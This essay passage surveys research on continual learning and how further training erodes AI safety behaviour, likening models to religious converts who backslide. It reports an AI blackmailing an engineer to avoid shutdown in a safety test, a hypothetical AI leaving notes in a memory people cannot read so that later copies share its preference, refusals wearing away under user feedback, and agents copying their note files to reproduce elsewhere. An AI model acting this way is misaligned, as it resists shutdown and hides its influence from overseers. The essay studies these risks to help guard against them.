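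In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on general instructions, then school mathematics, then medical exam questions, then reading comprehension. The medical training cut the model's accuracy in mathematics by 32.5 percentage points, to 44.1%. But Llama 3.1 8B went through the same sequence and on average lost nothing on its earlier tasks, so calling such forgetting "inevitable" seems too strong.

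Developers have two common remedies. They can mix old material in with the new, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

### How harmless training makes a model less safe

A model can lose safety behaviour in the same way as mathematical ability. Bach and colleagues used LoRA for the whole four-task sequence, and none of the tasks was meant to teach anything harmful. Before this training, attacks drawn from a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B and 3.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7% and 44.2%, and the rate on Qwen3 4B was 16.6%.

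The researchers suspected that some examples did more damage than others. An example's gradient measures how the weights would have to change for the model to predict that example better. A large gradient means the model's current behaviour is far from the example's answer. The researchers trained models on sets of 3,000 examples, chosen in different ways from 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers.

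| Examples used for further training | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were typically questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks. An assistant that normally explains itself at length has to change a lot to answer in one word. It's unclear why this would make it more willing to help with a crime, but training away the long explanations may also weaken other habits from post-training, including refusal.

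Leaving out those examples also reduced the erosion considerably in the four-task sequence, but did not stop it. Attack success fell to 10.2% on Qwen 2.5, 18.3% on Llama and 6.0% on Qwen3. The method required about 50% more computing.

Models that generate their own training material have the same problem. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model became less safe, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the refund agent. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

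### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed a general reason for this fragility. They call it elasticity, the tendency of a model to return towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one stiff and one loose. When something pulls on the pair, the loose spring stretches further. In the comparison, stiffness stands for the amount of training data:

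F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL

F is the force, |Dᵢ| is the size of one set of training data, and ΔD_KL is how much additional training moves the model's behaviour away from the behaviour in that data. The force is the same for both sets, so the model's behaviour moves further from the smaller set. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, a little additional training will disturb what the model learned in post-training about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

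The mathematics behind this describes a model that learns all the data together, but companies train in stages, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally. If the pull towards pretraining depends on relative size, though, it may be weaker in recent models, because companies now put much more into post-training.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they called resistance, was that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. They saved three versions of each model during one round of fine-tuning, collected replies from each version, and trained the versions on one another's replies. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) was lower when a later version trained on an earlier version's replies than in the reverse case. Some differences were tiny, and the largest was about 0.1. The two directions also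 used different text, so the earlier versions' replies may just have been easier to predict.

The second prediction was rebound, meaning that a model with more post-training falls back faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Good behaviour meant positive film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. Models trained on more good examples did better at first, but a small number of bad examples made them drop faster and end up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were already near their pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

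A model with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain the faster drop but not why those models ended up worse. A more serious limitation is that the second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the models may have changed back without any natural tendency to do so. In the same way, a man may lose his religion because his new friends spend every evening arguing against it.

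A later paper, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), describes fine-tuning models on one kind of data and then on reversed or unrelated data. Performance quickly returned to its starting level, however long the first round had lasted. In another later study, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and compared the results with each model's pretrained version. The more damaging examples left models closer to the pretrained version and further from the post-trained one than the less damaging examples did.

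The size of the movement varied between the models. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, Qwen 2.5's divergence was 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its post-trained version, so by this measure it ended up closer to the pretrained one. Llama 3.1's divergences were 0.51 and 0.14, so it was still much closer to its post-trained version. The researchers also checked whether the damaging examples pushed the weights themselves back towards their pretrained values, and found a weak to moderate tendency in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

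### Is this backsliding?

The return towards pretrained behaviour resembles backsliding more than persona drift does, mainly because it lasts. A user who opens a new conversation with one of Bach and colleagues' models gets the same weakened assistant. To recover the earlier behaviour, someone has to restore the earlier weights or retrain the model, and retraining may only partly work.

Elasticity also has a clearer direction than persona drift, which may not lead back to anything. The researchers had the earlier model and could measure the distance to it. A pretrained model has no single character, but researchers can measure how it continues a given text. Partial movement back towards that behaviour is enough for the comparison, since backsliding includes partial returns. Elasticity also fits the evidence from animals that later learning covers earlier learning without erasing it, though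 a rat's earlier behaviour can return when the rat is put back in its old box, whereas these models needed further training.

The comparison between converts and models is weakest on causes. Of the four main reasons why converts backslide, only the survival of old learning has a clear counterpart in the models, unlike missing old companions or becoming disillusioned. The models became easier to talk into harmful acts after training on short answers to factual questions. This is like a convert losing part of his faith from studying bookkeeping, without any influence from his classmates. People don't normally seem to forget in this way, perhaps because the hippocampus can store new memories without disturbing older ones.

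Most of the other lasting changes in deployed systems are new behaviors rather than returns to old ones. The refund agent, the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version of Composer that made broken tool calls had all picked up something that feedback rewarded, much like a convert who has learned what to say to please the congregation.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

In 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reported the forecast along with a more cautious remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the problem might be easier than it seemed. By early December 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true in the sense most people would have understood. The leading general-purpose models still have frozen weights between releases, and they keep mostly text from one conversation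 to the next.

In the same article, Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said that a system that learned as people do would gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was facing, and learn the new lesson without forgetting old ones. Composer falls well short of this standard, since engineers design its rewards and fix them whenever the model finds a way round them.

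Weight updates are nevertheless spreading as a commercial service. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person company, has raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation. Its customers connect an openly available model to their own software, and the platform retrains it on feedback about the model's work. One customer, Harvey, uses the platform to teach models the details of analysing contracts. The founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, which they consider much safer than letting a system improve itself unsupervised.

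Researchers are also trying to build models that can learn without overwriting themselves. Google's Titans design combines a frozen main model with a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, another Google project, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. According to Transformer, the model built this way, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's tests showed that HOPE forgot less than a standard model, but they did not show that it could learn new skills in real settings. Liu thought it probably just forgot "a little bit less". The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still places humans ahead of AI at continual learning.

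A defender of the forecast could reply that text is enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model with a context window of a million tokens that reserves half for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the company may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. The figures are invented, but companies do now release models every few months. This arrangement might count as "satisfying" if the word means only that a system gets better at a particular job over time.

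Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results are a problem for this plan. In their experiment, 20,000 tokens of harmless notes were enough to make agents leak more passwords, and the plan allows for 25 times as many tokens. Better models may handle long notes more safely, since Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase in leaks of the four models tested and Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest.

Lack of trust is one thing holding back routine changes to the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that notes and revised instructions are cheap, easy to inspect and easy to reverse. Before a company lets a deployed model's weights change continually, it needs to know that bad data won't poison the model, that the model won't lose existing abilities, and that it can restore an earlier version. Testing is especially difficult. The Oxford Martin AI Governance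 Initiative imagines a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model the company evaluated. Cursor handles this by testing every new version before release, which is possible because its model changes every few hours rather than with every message.

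## Would continual learning make models more like converts?

The objection from time would no longer apply to a model that kept learning after release, because the model, like a convert, would carry something from each day into the next. How closely it resembled a convert would still depend on what it learned from, and a coding assistant's work has little in common with life in a congregation.

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays on large language model (LLM) agents, Subramani, Arike and colleagues examine how continual learning could affect an agent's values. They use the term in its wide sense, which includes stored notes.

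### Three routes to different values

During post-training, a company chooses what a model learns from. It can remove exercises that reward cheating and add material about how the model should behave. The third essay in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that a model that learned on the job would do much of its learning from tasks nobody had chosen with its values in mind. This would in effect be another round of post-training, aimed at doing well in whatever job it had. Jobs change people in this way too. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. The essay also mentions an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing.

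There is already some evidence for this route. The refund agent and the sycophantic GPT-4o both picked up behaviour that somebody's approval had rewarded.

A model's values might also change because it thinks about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for the process by which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that maximising welfare is what matters. This may lead to more concern for animals, which many people would welcome, but it may also lead to an argument for killing everyone to end suffering.

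Suppose an office agent breaks bad news gently to customers and holds back alarming drafts until it has checked them. It then writes a note that both habits keep people calm. If it makes keeping people calm its rule, then it may begin to do something neither habit required, such as playing down a safety fault.

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers don't expect agents to reflect on their goals much, because an agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether it is worth reaching. They reply that any long task involves deciding whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, and that some situations would naturally extend the question to larger ones, such as when helpfulness conflicts with honesty or when nobody has worked out what people want. Anthropic encourages such reflection in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values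 it wants the model to have. The company hopes Claude will examine those values and come to endorse them. Until recently, anything a model concluded in this way disappeared at the end of the conversation, but a model that kept learning could save it.

Systematizing values is the route most like conversion. A model that had systematized its values would trace its reasons for acting to a single aim, much as Snow and Machalek's converts traced events of every kind to a single cause. This route is largely speculative, because the case for it rests on what capable agents would find useful and on what philosophers have done.

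The remaining route is spread between copies of a model. At present, one conversation can influence another mainly through people. For example, the essay describes "spiral personas", characters that have persuaded users to bring them up in many chats and to post prompts online that recreate them. Copies that shared a memory could influence each other without people. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that secretly favours better treatment for AI systems and occasionally leaves a note, in a memory that people can't read, to give later copies the same preference.

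In the Redwood essay, Alex Mallen argues that values of this sort would be especially likely to spread, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape its successors. Similarly, a religion whose members are told to recruit will usually outgrow one whose members aren't. But his argument is about which values would spread once they existed, and it gives less reason to expect these values to arise in the first place.

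The routes could also combine. An agent might learn to seek high ratings, decide on reflection that earning them is its purpose, and write this down where every other copy will read it.

### Changes that people can see and undo

How dangerous this would be depends on the kind of update. Subramani and colleagues draw three distinctions, all matters of degree.

| | Easier to manage | Harder to manage |
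|---|---|---|
| How far the system can move | Bounded: it stays fairly close to the version that the company tested | Unbounded: it can move any distance from that version |
| Whether people can read the change | Readable: a note in plain English | Unreadable: a change to millions of weights that nobody can interpret |
| Who receives the change | Individual: one agent or one customer's system | Shared: every copy |

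A short file of notes about one customer, which people can read and delete, usually falls on the left of every row, and a shared weight update of unlimited size usually falls on the right. But some weight changes may be interpretable, and a memory can consist of stored activations instead of text.

They think companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public a system with unbounded, unreadable updates, at least if something safer can do most office work. But they expect open versions to appear once the technique is common, and if these were much more capable, the leading companies might feel pressure to release their own. Companies might also keep such systems for their own research and release a tested snapshot every so often, in which case ordinary users would still get models with frozen weights.

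### Would notes be enough?

If models can learn well enough from notes, companies have less reason to let weights change. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that notes are enough for most work. On this view, people have to change their brains to learn because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, whereas a model can hold the equivalent of several novels. HunterJay thinks current systems learn poorly from notes mainly because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and how that copy will react to reading the notes.

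HunterJay suggests training models to write and use notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, which fresh copies would then use on other, mostly similar tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. HunterJay concedes that this might push models towards dense notes that people struggle to read. Such notes would lose much of their advantage over weights.

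The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks real understanding has to be in the weights. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he proposes removing all traces of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text, then putting the textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that went beyond the books. The ideas build on one another, so someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand an eigenvector. For each word it writes, a model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and for the next word it starts again at the first layer with the same weights. Byrnes thinks this allows too few steps to build one new idea on another. A student with the same books would succeed after some weeks because her brain would have changed as she studied.

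One reader replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it goes, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones that its early layers take in quickly. Byrnes answered that the model must read such an explanation under the same limits as a textbook page, though nobody had run an experiment to settle the question.

HunterJay and Byrnes may disagree less than they seem to. HunterJay's examples are things like a company's preferred language, while Byrnes is mainly concerned with whole new fields of science. Values are probably closer to HunterJay's examples, because pretraining has already acquainted models with most of the outlooks that people hold. This is why Lu and colleagues could get a model to act as a zealot or a prophet with a short instruction. So even if no note could teach a model linear algebra, a note might change which outlook it acts on.

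### What would take the place of the congregation?

In Berger and Luckmann's account, converts stay converted because the people around them treat the new view as ordinary. A model that kept learning after deployment would have little support of this kind, because it would learn from users, and most users want to get something done. They would reward the model for being useful, and sometimes for being agreeable, but few would care whether it kept the character its developer had given it.

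An employer's targets might affect the model more than users' approval does, because they are more definite and apply all the time. If a firm rewards an agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent may learn to discourage people from complaining. Subramani and colleagues worry particularly about jobs that last for weeks, because these may favour agents that plan around a distant result.

Other copies of the model look more like fellow believers, because they start with the same values. But copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Members of a congregation converted for different reasons and notice different things, so one of them may see that another is in trouble. Copies that had all learned to please users would be more likely to confirm one another's judgement.

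Of these influences, only continued character training, which teaches a model what sort of assistant to be, would be meant to preserve the original outlook. The essay suggests that a developer could give a model a little of this training every day before returning it to users. Wesley did roughly the same when he gathered his listeners into societies, though his converts, unlike a model, could choose to stop coming.

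### Why safety tests would expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how users' approval could weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending harm. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot refuses when evaluators ask it to write malicious software before its release. After release, some users object to its refusals, for example by explaining that they are security professionals who need the code to test a network. Often this is true. If CodeBot's weights move towards whatever satisfies users, it will learn that people who object usually have a good reason, and it will comply more readily.

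Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who object are honest. If CodeBot gives way to all of them, the five liars are pleased too, so the feedback shows 100 satisfied users and no harm. If it stands firm, it gets 100 complaints, 95 of them justified. Each small change in its weights makes sense given this feedback, which never includes what the five liars did with the code.

The evaluators' report would then describe a model that nobody was using. CodeBot might also have learned about breaking into systems from security researchers with legitimate questions, or learned to be more careful when a question looks like part of a test. An attacker could also mislead it on purpose by giving it one bad example at a time. This would be harder to catch than bad examples in a customer's fine-tuning data, which a company can inspect all together.

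Testing more often would help, but thorough tests are expensive, and the model could also learn from them. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a February 2026 talk, Chan warns that a model tested repeatedly might adapt to the tests. Systems that learn only through notes are also hard to test. Evaluators can invent a large memory before release, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that it would contain the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work.

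The Oxford article proposes several responses. Regulators could limit how far a model may differ from the version evaluators tested, and require new tests if it goes further. Developers could log what the model learns, or keep the parts that govern safety separate from the parts that change. Regulators could also monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. By the article's own account, none of these ideas is fully developed.

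The limit on drift depends on how people measure drift. Perhaps one in 10,000 of the requests CodeBot receives is for malware. Its answers to these could change completely while its average answer barely changed, so the measure would have to give dangerous requests much more weight than their share of all requests. The article also suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, which might weaken before behaviour changes, but current methods for studying these mechanisms are designed for a model that doesn't change.

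Separating the fixed parts from the changing ones is difficult because neural networks don't store safety and skill in different weights. Chan is somewhat encouraged by the example of people, and by the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, with the most strongly held at the centre and those most exposed to experience at the edge. The surveys of adults partly support this hope, since people can evidently learn a great deal without changing their values much. But Chan also asks how anyone could ensure that the central beliefs were the right ones.

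### A hundred exposures with correction

Continued character training could make a large difference even if each session did little. Without it, a model that learned from every exposure would end with a commitment of 0.37, like the convert in the earlier example whose 100 evenings with old friends each multiplied his commitment by 0.99.

Now suppose that after each exposure the developer halves the gap between the model's present value, x, and the original 1.0:

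xₙ₊₁ = 1 − ½(1 − 0.99xₙ)

After the first exposure the model is at 0.99, and correction brings it to 0.995. The value settles where each exposure lowers it by as much as correction raises it. Setting xₙ₊₁ equal to xₙ gives x = 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99, and the model would stay there however many exposures followed.

Other kinds of correction give quite different results.

| Corrective training | Value after 100 exposures |
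|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Halves the gap from the original after every exposure | 0.99 |
| Removes a tenth of the gap from the original after every exposure | 0.92 |
| Halves the gap from the original once, after the last exposure | 0.68 |
| Halves the gap from the previous version after every exposure | 0.61 |

Frequent weak correction works better here than one strong correction at the end. The last row shows the danger of comparing each version only with the one before it, as Cursor does when deciding whether to release an update. Each change looks acceptable, but the changes accumulate. A limit on the total change from the version that evaluators first tested would avoid this.

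The example assumes that one number can describe a model's values, that every exposure has the same effect, and that the developer knows what behaviour corresponds to 1.0 and can train towards it. Real correction may be much weaker, as it was when Shao and colleagues tried to repair a model with a round of safety training. Correction also has to affect the behaviour that is changing. If the developer's training keeps CodeBot polite but doesn't affect its refusals, its politeness may stay at 0.99 while its refusals fall to 0.37.

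### How far does character training reach?

The evidence from 2026 on this last assumption is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could do something plainly wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

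The most efficient training used examples that were much less like the test. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples brought misbehaviour close to zero, about as low as 85 million tokens of examples in which the model resisted temptation. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment, whereas training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misbehaviour on other measures. Models learn very differently than the listeners in Kelman's science education experiment did, but in both cases reasons seem to have had a wider effect than example or authority.

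Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in another the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they had chosen the later tasks to make the model less harmful, so the experiment was like following a convert who spends the next year in a monastery. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating, as some jobs might. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* has a similar limitation, because the researchers did not test whether their improvements survived extensive training on other tasks.

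OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, reports a more discouraging result from a related method. Researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, another on documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained on reasoning and coding, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the versions differed as expected. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, the difference mostly disappeared, and on one benchmark the version trained on documents about bad behavior behaved better than the one trained on documents about good behavior.

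The two companies' results don't directly conflict. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and its reasons in detail, and its models then learned to act as an assistant. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and used only one kind of fictional scenario. Still, its result suggests that later training for skill can override earlier training on character.

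In December, Lindsey (2026) described Anthropic's own progress cautiously in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's team, which studies the internal workings of models, thinks that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the obvious kind of training hardly carried over, but it also suggests that the better methods had still not solved the problem seven months later. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next essay in Subramani and colleagues' series, calls for character training strong enough to survive even direct fine-tuning of the weights, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

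### What a learning model might do better

Continual learning could also make a model's values easier to maintain. When a deployed model misbehaves today, the developer often adds an instruction to the system prompt. A model that could learn quickly might instead learn from a correction and apply it to similar cases from then on. Subramani and colleagues hope for this, though they point out that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values well.

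Notes in plain language would also let people inspect what an agent had chosen to remember. A monitoring program could read the notes as well as check what the agent was doing at the moment. One reader of the essay suggested that an agent's choice of memories might be better evidence of its values than its answers, because the choice would be harder to fake.

A model that remembered its past work might also be able to check whether it had changed, as a convert can after many evenings with old friends, and to explain its earlier actions. Explaining them is often difficult now because the software may have removed the model's reasoning or part of the conversation by the time anyone asks.

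However, an agent that remembers its past may not remember it accurately. If it writes and shortens its own notes, it could retell its past much as converts do, keeping the episodes that make its current habits look reasonable. A log that the agent couldn't edit would be a useful check, and few converts have anything comparable.

### Copying, rollback and many lives

Even a model that learned every day and had something like a congregation would differ from a convert, because other people could restore it to an earlier state. OpenAI could bring back the earlier GPT-4o, but a church can't return a lapsed member to the state he was in before he lapsed. Rolling a model back also removes anything worth keeping that it has learned since. The longer a company waits, the more it loses, so it may hesitate to undo a change that it would have reversed at once in the first week.

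People can also copy what a model has learned. A new model that takes over its predecessor's notes, as HunterJay proposes, benefits from experience it never had. Converts can't pass on their experience this way. They can tell their children about it, but most of the first children born into the Unification Church left anyway. Easy copying also creates a risk. If everything distinctive about an agent is in a few text files, it could reproduce itself on another computer by copying them, without anyone having to steal the model's weights.

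Unlike a convert, one model can have thousands of conversations in the same hour. If all of them feed a single update, the next version will have learned from a schoolteacher, a fraudster and a widower at once, and each of them will affect how it treats the other two. If each customer's copy learns separately, the copies will grow apart. Chan asks her audience to imagine that half the world's adults have a personal assistant that is continually learning about their lives. Some of those assistants might keep the character their developer gave them while others lost it, so researchers would have to report the percentage in which the training had lasted, as with the people who joined the Unification Church in London. Researchers could also start a thousand copies from the same weights and vary only whom each one learned from, which Barker could not have done with the people in her study.
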